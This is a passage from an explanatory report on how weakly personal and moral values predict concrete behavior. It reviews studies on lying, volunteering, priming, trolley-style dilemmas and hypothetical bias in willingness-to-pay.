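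Adding up acts helped here too. For each value, the researchers combined the ten acts that correlated most with it. These totals correlated .32 with their values on average, ranging from .25 to .45. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the ten acts using the same people they tested them on. With 703 people and 209 acts, the ten largest correlations would average about .09 even if the value were unrelated to all the acts. If those ten acts correlated .10 with each other, their total would correlate about .21 with the value by chance.

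This is not a serious worry for tradition or for self-direction in thought, whose totals reached .45 and for which several single acts correlated near or above .30. It matters more for the two kinds of benevolence in the newer theory, whose totals were .31 and .32 although no single act correlated above .16, positively or negatively. Choosing the acts in one half of the sample and testing them in the other would have resolved the worry.

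In a second study, Skimina and colleagues tried to avoid errors of memory. An app prompted 374 Poles seven times a day for a week to write down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes. They also said whether they had chosen the activity and how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it. They reported 13,873 acts and described almost a third of them as imposed by other people or by circumstances.

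The analysis covered only acts that people had chosen. Watching television was associated mostly with hedonism, traveling in a vehicle with personal security, and cleaning and cooking with caring for others. Some of the questions did not work as intended. Sleep was strongly linked to power over resources because the question for that value was whether it had been important to "gain some advantage for yourself".

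The second study is good evidence about what people feel they are pursuing at a given moment, but weaker evidence about whether values predict behavior. Participants still reported both their own acts and the values behind them, and the researchers did not test whether people who generally rate a value highly did more of the matching acts.

It does show one way a correlation can understate the influence of values. People linked their work both to achievement and to doing what others expect, which Schwartz's theory treats as opposing goals. If one colleague stays late to get ahead and another to please the boss, neither value will correlate much with hours worked, even though both colleagues are acting on their values.

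### Catching people in a lie

Direct observation avoids relying on self-reports of behavior. In *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, Feldman, Chao and colleagues observed whether people would tell a small lie. They paid 135 workers in India ten US cents each to fill out a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers first answered the 21 portraits. They then read that the European Union was funding the survey and that its rules required a two-cent bonus for EU residents. They also read that nobody could determine their location, which was untrue because the software recorded it.

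Thirteen percent of the workers, or about 18 people, lied by claiming to live in the EU. Lying correlated .20 with self-enhancement (power and achievement) and −.20 with conservation (security, conformity and tradition). If half of the workers were high in self-enhancement and half were low, a correlation of .20 would mean that about 20 of every 100 high scorers lied, compared with about 6 of every 100 low scorers. With only 135 workers, the true correlation with self-enhancement could plausibly be from about .03 to .36. The results of two pretests with 72 students in Hong Kong were in the same direction.

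These correlations are almost the same as the ones Feldman and colleagues found for attitudes, when neither set is corrected for unreliable measurement. Their meta-analysis of 12 samples with 105,928 people compared values with how acceptable people found things like cheating on taxes, or how likely they thought they were to do such things themselves. Before correction, self-enhancement correlated .21 with these answers and conservation −.18. Feldman and colleagues describe the correlations for lying as weaker, but they compare uncorrected figures for lying with corrected figures for attitudes (.31 and −.26). So there is no sign here that values predict dishonest behavior less well than they predict attitudes toward it, though a single small study can't rule that out.

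Self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) did not predict who lied. The correlation was .10, in the opposite direction from the one expected, and well within the range of chance. Feldman and colleagues had expected a weak link because they thought caring about others keeps people from doing harm, and this lie broke a rule without hurting anyone in particular. They expected rule-breaking to depend more on how much people value order. A later meta-analysis, *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, finds both shared and distinct motives behind prosocial and antisocial behavior. If the motives differ, researchers can't predict cheating simply by reversing the values that predict helping.

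In a field test, Feldman and colleagues analyzed the status updates of 1,024 Facebook users who had filled out a values questionnaire and posted more than 50 updates. They scored the updates for dishonesty using a formula from earlier research, in which liars had used fewer pronouns such as "I" and "she", fewer words such as "but" and "without", more verbs of motion and more negative emotion words. They did not check whether any of the updates were true. The dishonesty scores correlated .10 with self-enhancement and −.09 with conservation.

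This is thin evidence about lying. In earlier research, the formula distinguished lies from truths with up to 67% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. A person who posts angry updates about a commute will also score as somewhat dishonest. The Facebook study shows that values are slightly related to how people write on Facebook, and only the Mechanical Turk study shows a relation to an actual lie.

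### Stronger links among people who care more

All of these studies use one correlation for the whole sample. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, suspected that this hides a difference between people who care a lot about a value and people who hardly care. Whether Anna's brother rates nature at 1 or 2 out of 6 will make no difference to whether he recycles, because that depends on the council's collection schedule. For Anna, going from 5 to 6 might mean buying no meat instead of just buying less.

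A quantile correlation uses the whole sample to measure how closely two things are related at a chosen point in the distribution, such as the top tenth. Calculating r only among people who rate nature highly would be misleading, because their ratings are all close together and a narrow range shrinks a correlation.

A quantile correlation can be defined by extending ordinary correlation. The size of an ordinary correlation, r, is the square root of the product of two slopes, one from the line that predicts behavior from the value and the other from the line that predicts the value from behavior. This holds whatever scales the scores use. Both lines predict averages. A quantile correlation at the 90th percentile combines the two slopes in the same way, but each line is drawn so that about 90% of people fall below it. Repeating this at other percentiles, such as the 10th and 50th, shows whether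 the relation gets stronger or weaker from low to high percentiles.

In a large and varied sample, Lee and colleagues found that a value was more strongly related to everyday behavior among people who considered it more important. This was true both of behaviors the researchers had chosen to express a value and of behaviors that depend heavily on circumstances, such as the share of a person's spending that goes to clothes and shoes.

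The finding is useful for prediction because it means a high score is more informative than a low one. A very high score for tradition is a reason to expect someone to attend church, while the difference between two low scores means little. But people again reported their own behavior. Those who rate a value very highly probably also have the strongest wish to see themselves as living by it, so the bias from using self-reports for both values and behavior could be largest where the correlations are highest. Lee and colleagues' pattern would be more convincing if it also appeared in a shop's purchase records.

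### Three Dutch studies of moral values

The most discouraging results come from van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*. They studied general moral values, the broad ideals, such as care and fairness, that people use to judge right and wrong. These overlap with benevolence and universalism but are measured with different questionnaires. They asked about concrete behavior, such as hours spent caring for someone, rather than using vague descriptions like "I try to help others", which a person could answer from self-image alone.

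They report most results as a standardized coefficient (β), which one can read roughly like a correlation after accounting for gender, age and education.

In the first study, 2,320 members of a Dutch survey panel rated how relevant six considerations were to their moral judgments, such as whether someone was cruel or acted unfairly. Three months later, they reported their volunteering and informal care. Their ratings predicted neither. For hours of informal care, β was .03, which is indistinguishable from zero. A person who scored ten points higher on the 6-to-36 scale might have a 10% probability of volunteering instead of 8%, and even that difference could be due to chance. However, the volunteering question combined churches with human rights and environmental groups, and people may volunteer at a church for reasons other than care and fairness.

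In May 2020, during the first COVID lockdown in the Netherlands, students recruited 1,396 people for the second study, two-thirds of them under 25. Van den Berg and colleagues compared four moral values (group loyalty, reciprocity, deference and fairness) with how well people said they followed three groups of official rules. The strongest link was between fairness and social distancing (β = .15). Fairness also predicted hand washing and other hygiene (.10), and group loyalty had coefficients of .06 to .08 for all three groups of rules. Together, the four values explained 1.3% to 2.7% more of the variance than age, gender and education alone.

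Both measures in this study were noisy, with reliabilities of about .6 for fairness and for social distancing. Correcting the .15 for this noise, as if it were a correlation, would raise it to about .25. That is still not strong, and this was the best of the twelve results.

The third study is the closest to Anna's case. Its researchers asked 2,379 panel members on how many of the past 28 days they had eaten chicken and how often they ate meat replacements such as tofu or vegetarian burgers. The researchers compared the same six general items with six items about animals, such as whether society has a moral obligation to promote animal welfare.

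| Behavior | β for general moral values | β for values about animals |
|---|---|---|
| Days with chicken | .01 | −.07 |
| Eating meat replacements | .07 | .23 |

For meat replacements, values about animals were about three times as predictive as general values. When van den Berg and colleagues put both in the same model, the general values' coefficient dropped to .02, so they added almost nothing to what the specific values predicted. This is another example of correspondence. As this report uses the terms, a view about the treatment of animals is closer to an attitude than to a value.

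Chicken is a strange choice as the only measure of meat eating. It would include Anna's roast chicken at her mother's but not her burger, and someone who gives up beef for the climate may well eat more chicken. The result for meat replacements is probably a better guide, although half the sample had never tried any.

These coefficients are surprisingly small, since measuring both values and behavior by self-report should have raised them. But the questions about values and behavior were often in different surveys, and self-image is less likely to affect answers about the number of days with chicken than answers about doing risky things for the thrill of it. Another explanation is that the questionnaires let people rate everything as important. The researchers note that such ratings do not capture how people weigh one moral value against another. Schwartz's scores at least partly do, because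 they subtract each person's average answer, so the Dutch results don't settle how well those scores predict behavior.

### Effect sizes side by side

The correlation between a broad personal value and a single concrete act is probably between zero and about .2. It can be higher when the act is central to the value, as prayer is to tradition, or when researchers combine many acts into one score.

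The correlations in the table below do not shrink steadily from self-report to observation. But the rows differ in the act measured as well as the method, and lying for two cents may be easier to predict from values than eating chicken. A fair comparison would measure the same act by both self-report and observation. For attitudes, Kraus found higher correlations when people reported their own behavior than when it was observed, and there is no obvious reason why values should be different.

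| How researchers measured behavior | Study | Values and behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report, single acts | Skimina and colleagues | 19 values, 209 everyday acts | Mostly weak, at most r = .37 |
| Self-report, ten best acts added up | Skimina and colleagues | 19 values, everyday acts | r = .25 to .45, average .32 (probably inflated) |
| Self-report | van den Berg and colleagues | Care and fairness, hours of informal care | β = .03 |
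| Self-report | van den Berg and colleagues | Fairness, social distancing | β = .15 |
| Self-report | van den Berg and colleagues | Values about animals, meat replacements | β = .23 |
| Partners' reports | Schwartz and colleagues (2017) | 19 values, behaviors chosen to express them | Opposing values promote and inhibit the same behavior |
| Guess from wording of Facebook posts | Feldman and colleagues | Self-enhancement, dishonesty | r = .10 |
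| Observation | Feldman and colleagues | Self-enhancement, lying for two cents | r = .20 |
| Observation | Feldman and colleagues | Conservation, lying for two cents | r = −.20 |

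## Why do people act against values they hold, and when do they act on them?

Values correlate weakly with single acts, but people can sincerely hold a value and still fail to act on it for many reasons. Psychologists have tried to identify the steps at which this happens.

### Four stages from value to act

The psychologist James Rest proposed that a moral act requires four stages: noticing that the situation raises a moral question, judging which act is right, intending to do it, and doing it. Van den Berg and colleagues use these stages to explain why general moral values should predict concrete behavior poorly, as they did in the three Dutch studies.

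Suppose Anna values fairness, and her job includes scheduling weekend shifts. Omar, the newest employee, has worked nearly every Sunday since he started.

Anna may not notice how many Sundays each person works, because she always copies last month's schedule and never counts. Or she may know the numbers but not see a question of fairness that concerns her, because Omar knew about the weekend work when he took the job, or because the manager signs off on the schedule. Van den Berg and colleagues list blaming the victim and shifting responsibility to others among the reasons a value people hold may never enter into a decision.

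If Anna does notice, she has to judge what would be fair. Everyone could work the same number of Sundays, but colleagues who have already worked Sundays for ten years may feel they have earned a rest. She can value fairness and still not know which arrangement is right.

Anna may then fail to form the intention, because any fairer schedule would have her work more Sundays too, and her senior colleagues expect her to keep theirs free. Even being in a hurry can stop people at this stage or an earlier one. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those told they were late, 10% offered help, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped.

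Finally, Anna may intend to change the schedule but not do it. For example, she might send out the old schedule again because two people called in sick on Friday.

Suppose she has a 70% chance of getting through each of the four stages once she has got through the ones before it. Her chance of changing the schedule out of concern for fairness is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. In about three out of four such situations, her concern doesn't lead her to change the schedule, although she values fairness in all of them. Removing one obstacle entirely, for example with software that counts everyone's Sundays, would raise her chance only to about 34%.

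The same reasoning gives a correlation. Suppose half of a large group value fairness, and anyone who does not act out of fairness still has a 10% chance of changing the schedule for some other reason, such as an order from the manager.

| Chance of passing each stage | Chance that the value leads to the act | People who value fairness and act | People who do not value it and act | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
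| .9 | .66 | 69% | 10% | .60 |
| .8 | .41 | 47% | 10% | .41 |
| .7 | .24 | 32% | 10% | .27 |
| .6 | .13 | 22% | 10% | .16 |

With these invented numbers, the correlation falls below .2 if people get through each stage about 60% of the time, even if they are neither indifferent nor dishonest.

Van den Berg and colleagues point out, however, that people often notice and judge at the same time, and that later stages can influence earlier ones. For example, if Anna dreads working Sundays, she may decide that the schedule was never unfair.

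### People disagree about which acts express a value

Two people can hold the same value equally strongly and still act differently, because they may regard different concrete acts as examples of it. Psychologists call these acts value instantiations. Van den Berg and colleagues give the example of two people driving their mothers to the hospital in an emergency. One speeds because he cares about his mother, and the other keeps to the limit because she cares about the people she might hit.

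Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe a study that asked people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to think of situations in which a value such as equality mattered. Some thought of treating all children alike, some of equal pay for women and men, and some of ending racism. Only Indians mentioned caste. Even within a country, it was rare for more than half of the people to give the same example.

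Disagreement of this kind can hide a strong influence of values. Suppose that everybody who cares about nature acts on it when choosing a car, and that among people who believe electric cars help the environment, valuing nature correlates .40 with buying one. Among people who believe that electric cars do harm, the correlation is −.40. If a share p of the population holds the first belief, and the two groups are otherwise alike, then

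overall r = (2p − 1) × .40

The overall correlation is .20 if three-quarters of people are in the first group, and zero if the two groups are the same size. In the second case, a researcher who did not ask about beliefs would conclude that caring about nature is unrelated to which cars people buy.

Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, tested whether such beliefs can reverse the effect of a value. They measured the values of 1,724 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person read three short stories about a choice, one on hiring an immigrant for an IT job, one on sharing a ride with a stranger, and one on taking a professional course. Each story had three versions, and the researchers assigned people to versions at random.

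One version of each scenario made the act seem to serve a particular value. The job applicant had suffered discrimination, other passengers called the driver "extremely careful", or the course instructor demanded complete trust and had students memorize the material. Another version made the act seem to go against that value. A former employee had accused the applicant of sexual harassment, the driver kept stopping for energy drinks as if he had been partying, or the instructor welcomed controversial topics. The third version left these details out.

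The table shows how many points people's intention to perform the act rose, on a 7-point scale, for each additional point they gave the value.

| Act | Value | Act seems to serve the value | No such details | Act seems to go against the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring the applicant | Universalism (concern for justice) | .52 | .32 | −.39 |
| Sharing the ride | Security (personal) | .03 | −.70 | −.56 |
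| Taking the course | Conformity (to rules) | .20 | .21 | −.13 |

In the hiring and course stories, the effect of the value reversed depending on the details. People who cared more about justice were more willing to hire the applicant who had faced discrimination and less willing to hire the one accused of harassment. Reassuring reviews of the driver removed a strong reluctance to take the ride among people who valued security, but did not make them keener on it than others. That reluctance was just as strong when the story gave no details about the driver's habits, presumably because people already believed that riding with strangers is risky.

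The changes in direction are impressive, but the effects are modest. The interaction between value and version explained about 6% of the variance in intentions for hiring, 2% for the ride and 1% for the course, after controlling for the other predictors. The study also measured intentions to hire or take the ride, not whether people did so, and the two can differ. *The Moderating Effect of Cultural Tightness on the Influence of Personal Values* (2025) reports two studies in which values and social norms consistently influenced people's intentions, but this influence did not carry over to their behavior.

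People also think of some acts more readily than others as examples of a value. According to Ponizovskiy and colleagues, people in Brazil see saving water as a typical way to protect the environment, while people in the United Kingdom think more readily of how they travel. If a British questionnaire measured environmental behavior by water use, people who care about nature might therefore appear to do little for it.

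### Most acts serve one value at the expense of another

People may agree that an act expresses one of their values and still not do it, because it conflicts with something else they value. EP Groningen, a group of environmental psychologists in the Netherlands, gives the example of a person who cares deeply about the environment but takes a plane instead of a train.

Suppose a friend asks Anna for Christmas week off, although he also had it last year. Saying yes would be loyal but unfair. In the simplest model, a person in Anna's position says yes if they rate loyalty as more important than fairness. Here are three people's ratings, on a scale up to 7.

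| Person | Fairness | Loyalty | Loyalty minus fairness | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 4 | −2 | Says no |
| Her colleague | 6 | 7 | 1 | Says yes |
| Her manager | 4 | 2 | −2 | Says no |

Anna and her colleague value fairness equally but act differently. The manager values fairness less than the colleague does but acts more fairly. Nobody could have predicted this from their fairness ratings alone, which is why the ranking of a person's values predicts behavior better than how strongly they endorse any one of them. Knowing that someone values kindness also hardly distinguishes them from their neighbors. Hanel and colleagues report that people in most countries rate benevolence as the most important value, followed by universalism, security and self-direction, and rate power as the least important.

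Schwartz's circle shows which values typically conflict, but not whether two values will conflict in a particular case. His questionnaire puts loyalty under benevolence and equality under universalism, which are neighbors on the circle. Loyalty and equality still conflict for Anna at Christmas, because she has only one week to give away.

A person's ranking of values can also change with the situation. Van den Berg and colleagues imagine a civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty and refuses to issue a permit to a friend without due procedure. If the same friend and a stranger were drowning and he could save only one, he would save his friend rather than toss a coin. A general ranking of values is an average over situations like these, so a researcher who uses it to predict behavior in a particular situation will sometimes be wrong.

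### Does it help to bring a value to mind?

*How Do Values Affect Behavior?* (Sagiv and Roccas, 2021) groups the ways values lead to behavior under three principles. Accessibility is how easily a value comes to mind, interpretation is what people take a situation or an act to mean for their values, and control is how people regulate what they do in light of their values. These correspond roughly to Rest's stages. Anna needs accessibility to notice the Sundays, interpretation to decide what would be fair, and control to go through with it on a busy Friday. Sagiv and Roccas say that past research has demonstrated some of the mechanisms they describe, while others still need testing.

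Researchers have tested accessibility, or how easily a value comes to mind, the most. They usually do this by priming, which means exposing people to related words or ideas. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes making a value more accessible from changing how important it is to someone. For example, a song can bring pleasure to mind for a person who does not consider pleasure important.

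The best-known experiments are the six studies in *Motivated decision-making* (2002) by Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland. In one, participants unscrambled 20 sentences made up of words about the environment. Such priming made people pay more attention to environmental information and choose more environmentally friendly products, but only if environmental values were central to how they saw themselves. In another study, making people focus on themselves led those with central altruistic values to donate in line with those values. If these results are right, a reminder helps people act on a value only if they already care about it.

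In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) suspected that many values are truisms, which people accept without having thought about why. Someone who has never needed a reason to be helpful may have none ready when helping becomes inconvenient. In their first experiment, people who thought about their reasons for valuing equality then treated members of their own group and another group, both created arbitrarily for the experiment, more equally than people who had only been reminded of equality. In the second, people who thought about their reasons for valuing helpfulness were more helpful than people who had rated their positive feelings about it.

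Priming people with one value can also make them act less on a competing one. In the last of five experiments in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009), 112 students memorized and sorted words about achievement, words about benevolence, or the names of foods. They then did a word search, and a researcher asked whether they would volunteer for further unpaid research. Compared with the food group, students primed with achievement found more words and volunteered less time. Those primed with benevolence volunteered more time and found somewhat fewer words, though the difference in words found could be due to chance.

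This is what Schwartz's circle predicts, but the effects are suspiciously large. The benevolence group volunteered more than the food group by about 1.2 standard deviations, which would put its average student above 88% of the food group. Sorting a few words would then have had over three times the effect of the programs Webb and Sheeran reviewed, which were designed to change people's intentions. In two of the earlier experiments, none of the differences between primed students and the control group were statistically significant.

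Attempts to repeat findings like these have had little success. *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* tested several established priming methods on a large online sample and a sample of the general population. Neither study found strong and consistent effects on values or behavior, although people's values did correlate with their choices, as in earlier research. *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (McCarthy et al., 2018) repeated a related classic experiment, which used sentences to prime hostility, in many laboratories. People who had read mostly hostile sentences judged a character only 0.08 scale points more hostile than did people who had read few of them.

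However, the meta-analysis *Priming Behavior* (2023) found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations on overt behavior across many kinds of primes, and the estimate held up under several corrections for unpublished failures. Such corrections rely on assumptions about which studies are missing, while fixing a study's plan in advance leaves less room for selective reporting. The two preregistered studies also tested values specifically. For both reasons, they are better evidence on whether reminding people of a value changes what they do. They suggest that the effect is small or hard to produce.

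There is less evidence on the effect of reasons. Two students at the University of Groningen adapted the 2001 experiments to environmental values. Landewe found that writing down reasons did not lead to more environmentally friendly behavior, although people who could think of more reasons behaved in a more environmentally friendly way. Korver measured how much time 72 participants would give to a litter-picking event and found no significant effect. An experiment with 36 people per group has only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, so Korver's result is only weak evidence against an effect. The original finding is still plausible, but it needs a large replication that uses equality and helpfulness, the values for which it was first found.

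### Do people state values to justify what they did?

Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people often infer their attitudes from their own acts, much as an onlooker would. This idea, called self-perception, reverses the order assumed so far, in which the value comes before the act. Bem was reinterpreting an experiment in which people were paid either $1 or $20 to praise a tedious peg-turning task, and those paid $1 later said they had enjoyed it more. He told outsiders about a man who had praised the task and how much the man had been paid. They also thought he had liked the task more if he had been paid only $1. The outsiders made this judgment without knowing how he felt, so the people in the original experiment may not have needed to consult their feelings either.

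Bem's demonstration shows only that people could work out their attitudes this way. A 1981 experiment by Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin gives more direct evidence that some do. They asked some people questions like "Have you ever recycled?", which bring to mind the times one did, and others questions like "Do you always recycle?", which bring to mind the times one didn't. Among people with poorly defined views about the environment, those asked the first kind of question described themselves as more pro-environmental. The wording made little difference to people with well-defined views. It would probably have little effect on Anna's answers about nature, but the answers of someone who has seldom thought about nature may mostly reflect which of their own acts they happened to remember.

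Connie Kristiansen and Mark Zanna argued in 1988 that people can also use values to justify their attitudes. Hanel and colleagues illustrate this with abortion, where people who favor access appeal to freedom and people who oppose it appeal to the sanctity of life. Each side may have reached its position from its value, or may have picked the value that best defends a position it already held. Values are so open to interpretation that it is easy to find one that fits. After a year of giving Omar the Sundays, Anna may say that fairness means rewarding seniority, and she will then be acting on her values without having changed the schedule.

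In 2009 the sociologist Stephen Vaisey responded to the view that people mostly use their stated values to make sense of their actions afterward, using a panel study of American teenagers. In interviews, the teenagers could not state clear principles for telling right from wrong. But a survey had also asked them to choose how they would decide what to do if they were unsure: do what makes them happy, do what gets them ahead, follow the advice of an adult they respect, or do what God or scripture says. Their choice strongly predicted their later behavior.

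Vaisey concluded that values can steer people who cannot explain them, because recognizing a principle as one's own is easier than putting it into words. If he is right, a hesitant or borrowed explanation is poor evidence that a person lacks values. Because the teenagers answered first and acted later, they could not have chosen their answers to justify those later acts, though they could have been justifying earlier ones. A teenager who picks scripture also probably has religious parents and friends, who make some behaviors harder whatever he believes.

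### Which comes first over the years?

To separate the two directions, researchers measure values and behavior at least twice in the same people. Comparing the later correlations is not enough. Suppose volunteering at age 15 correlates .25 with benevolence at age 16. It looks as if volunteering makes people more benevolent. But if volunteering and benevolence already correlated .30 at 15, and benevolence at 15 correlates .70 with benevolence at 16, stability alone would produce a correlation of .30 × .70, or .21. The coefficient for volunteering, after accounting for earlier benevolence, is

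(.25 − .21) / (1 − .30²) ≈ .04

Volunteering therefore predicts almost no change in benevolence. The researcher then uses the same calculation to see whether benevolence at 15 predicts a change in volunteering.

Little research examines how behavior affects values. DevelopmentAid's *From Behavior to Values* describes a project, funded by the European Research Council, that its proposal calls the first systematic study of the question. The proposal cites recent longitudinal studies of young people in which changes in behavior may have led to changes in values, and suggests that changing behavior could alter values more efficiently than addressing them directly. Grant applicants have an interest in making this case, but van den Berg and colleagues also read the research on basic values as showing that values and behavior influence each other.

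People's values change when their lives change. Russo and colleagues report shifts after people start university, become parents, migrate or experience war, and Hanel and colleagues cite a rise in conservation values among young Europeans after the 2008 financial crisis. These findings do not isolate the effect of behavior on values, because a new parent, for example, has new worries as well as new habits.

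Experiments could isolate the effect of behavior on values, but few last long enough. Russo and colleagues found 25 experiments that tried to change how important people considered a value. Many succeeded, but only two measured values again weeks or months later, and most of the participants were university students. Field experiments that change behavior for longer are rarer still. One is Salma Mousa's soccer league in Iraq, which six months later had changed players' behavior but not their attitudes. Values are usually more stable than attitudes, so if behavior does shape values, six months may be too short to detect it.

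## Do people do what they said they would once the stakes are real?

Two people who value benevolence can disagree about what it requires of them, but saying which option they would take in a described situation leaves little room for interpretation. If they then take the other option, a vague question can't explain the mismatch. Psychologists and economists have compared such predictions with real choices and found very mixed results.

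### Keeping money or sparing someone pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each to keep or spend over 20 rounds. In each round, a participant could pay up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to another person, and the full £1 cancelled it. Participants had felt a mild shock themselves and had met the other person, who secretly worked for the researchers. They watched the person's hand on a video that they believed was live but was actually a recording. At the end, a random draw would multiply their remaining money by up to ten, so someone who paid nothing could leave with £200.

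Another 26 people only read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

| | Real choice | Written scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount kept, out of £20 | £12.52 | £1.53 |
| Share of people who kept anything | 100% | 7% |

FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 88 other people to predict the result, and 74% wrongly expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real.

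However, the two groups answered slightly different questions. The written scenario asked whether people would keep their £20 or spend it to stop all the shocks. The average and spread of the answers are consistent with two of the 26 people saying they would keep everything and the other 24 nothing. The people with real money made 20 small decisions and spent about 37 pence each time, a compromise that was barely possible in the written scenario.

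In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues tried three more hypothetical versions on new participants. The first was a longer written scenario, and the second had people go through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the third, they also met the other person and felt the sample shock, so that only the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more in each version than in the one before it, and in the last they kept about as much as people had with real money. (That comparison involved only 15 and 20 people, so a true difference of £3 in either direction is still plausible.)

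People could therefore forecast selfish choices fairly accurately once they had experienced most of the situation, even with no money at stake. FeldmanHall and colleagues think that a bare description leaves people to imagine the rest, and that the rule against hurting others then outweighs hypothetical money. The sample shock may also have reassured people, because participants in the real version rated its pain at only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is milder than the word "painful" suggests.

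### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students in Ghent, one at a time, into a room with a cage of five mice and a cage with one mouse. After 20 seconds, the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked, but the students learned this only afterward.

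Of these students, 16% let the shock go to the five mice. Of 83 others who only read about the situation, 34% said they would. The real choice made people more willing to harm one mouse to spare five, while in Cambridge it made them more willing to harm someone for their own gain. But the students only partly believed that the choice was real. On average, they said they had been 55% sure that no shock would come, although most also said they had felt very uncomfortable.

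This study also tested whether students' hypothetical answers predicted their own behavior. All the students had rated ten written dilemmas modeled on the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Those who favored sacrificing one person were more likely to say they would redirect the shock, equivalent to a correlation of about .21. Among the students who faced actual mice, the equivalent correlation with actually redirecting it was about .08, which could easily be chance. Their ratings did predict how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable it made them.

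Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas do little to predict behavior. Critics replied that the data can't support this conclusion. By the conversion above, the true correlation for the real choice could be anywhere from about −.1 to nearly .3, which includes .21. Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalyzed the data using the difference between students' ratings of the two options in each dilemma. They found a somewhat stronger relation with the real choice (p = .077) and no evidence that the true relation was zero. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) objected to the difference score but called their own study "far from conclusive" and acknowledged that it had too few participants to show that the dilemmas predicted hypothetical choices better than real ones.

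Later studies suggest a weak relation rather than none. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people decided whether to let two volunteers receive a real shock or to redirect it to a third. According to the abstract, their answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted what they did, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

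*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) replaced the people in the trolley problem with other participants' one-dollar bonuses, which the trolley would destroy. Dickinson recruited 301 people who had answered ordinary trolley questions four to five years earlier, and their old answers still helped predict their choices. Few values questionnaires are tested against choices made so many years later, but the choices had the same format both times, and each stranger stood to lose only a dollar.

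### What people say they would pay

Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Suppose Anna tells an interviewer that she would pay up to $6 for a box of free-range eggs, but in the shop she never pays more than $4. The ratio of her stated maximum to her actual maximum is 1.5, and without hypothetical bias it would be 1.

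The question matters for public policy because governments often have to ask people how much they value things nobody sells, such as clean rivers or endangered species. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, collected 462 comparisons of stated and actual payments from 87 studies of private and public goods. Some of these studies used techniques meant to make the answers more realistic.

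| Comparisons | Number | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Without a correction technique | 291 | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| With a correction technique | 171 | 1.42 | 1.08 |

In a typical study, people say they would pay about 40% more than they actually do. The mean is higher, at twice what they pay, because a few extreme studies raise it. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) found an average overstatement of only 21% for consumer goods, though it was larger for expensive ones.

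Researchers commonly use three techniques to reduce the bias. In "cheap talk", they tell people that respondents usually exaggerate and ask them not to. In a certainty follow-up, they ask people how sure they are of their answers. With consequentiality, they stress that honest answers matter. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story* reports that Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu, in a meta-analysis of 132 studies, estimated that cheap talk reduced the bias by 41%, consequentiality by 95% and certainty follow-ups by 99%. The last figure probably overstates how well the method works. A researcher who already knows what people paid can find the level of certainty at which the "yes" answers match those payments, but one who needs a forecast has to guess that level.

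Most of the "real" payments in this literature also come from experiments. In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues reviewed studies in which people choose between options with different features and prices. 39 of the comparisons compared hypothetical choices with choices in a laboratory or survey that had real consequences, and only seven compared them with choices people made in ordinary life without knowing that researchers were recording them. People can also understate what they would pay. In most transport studies, for example, they say they would pay less to save travel time than their actual route choices imply.

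Ratios like these measure the gap between the amounts people state and the amounts people pay, but most of the studies behind them could not have tested whether those who state higher amounts also pay more. In about 86% of the comparisons that Atozou and colleagues collected, one group of people stated a price and a different group paid.

In some cases, real stakes hardly change what people choose. Aoki and Akai (2022), in *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment*, asked people in Japan to choose between mandarin oranges with different prices and carbon footprints. In the laboratory, participants were willing to pay 0.53 yen per gram of avoided emissions when they had to buy the oranges and 0.52 yen when they did not. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* reports that people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later in much the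 same way whether the money is real or imaginary. In one study of smokers, however, real cigarettes lost value with delay faster than imaginary ones did.

A survey can predict average behavior correctly and still misjudge how much a change affects that behavior, as Fitzgerald (2026) points out in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*. Suppose people say they would pay $3 for a plain carton of milk and do pay $3, but say they would pay $4 for one with a sustainability label and pay only $3.20. A researcher who tested only the plain carton would find no hypothetical bias, yet the survey would put the label's effect at $1 when it is really $0.20. Fitzgerald reanalyzed three experiments and found that the average bias was often a poor guide to the bias in estimated effects like the label's, sometimes even to its direction.

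### What employers said about former prisoners

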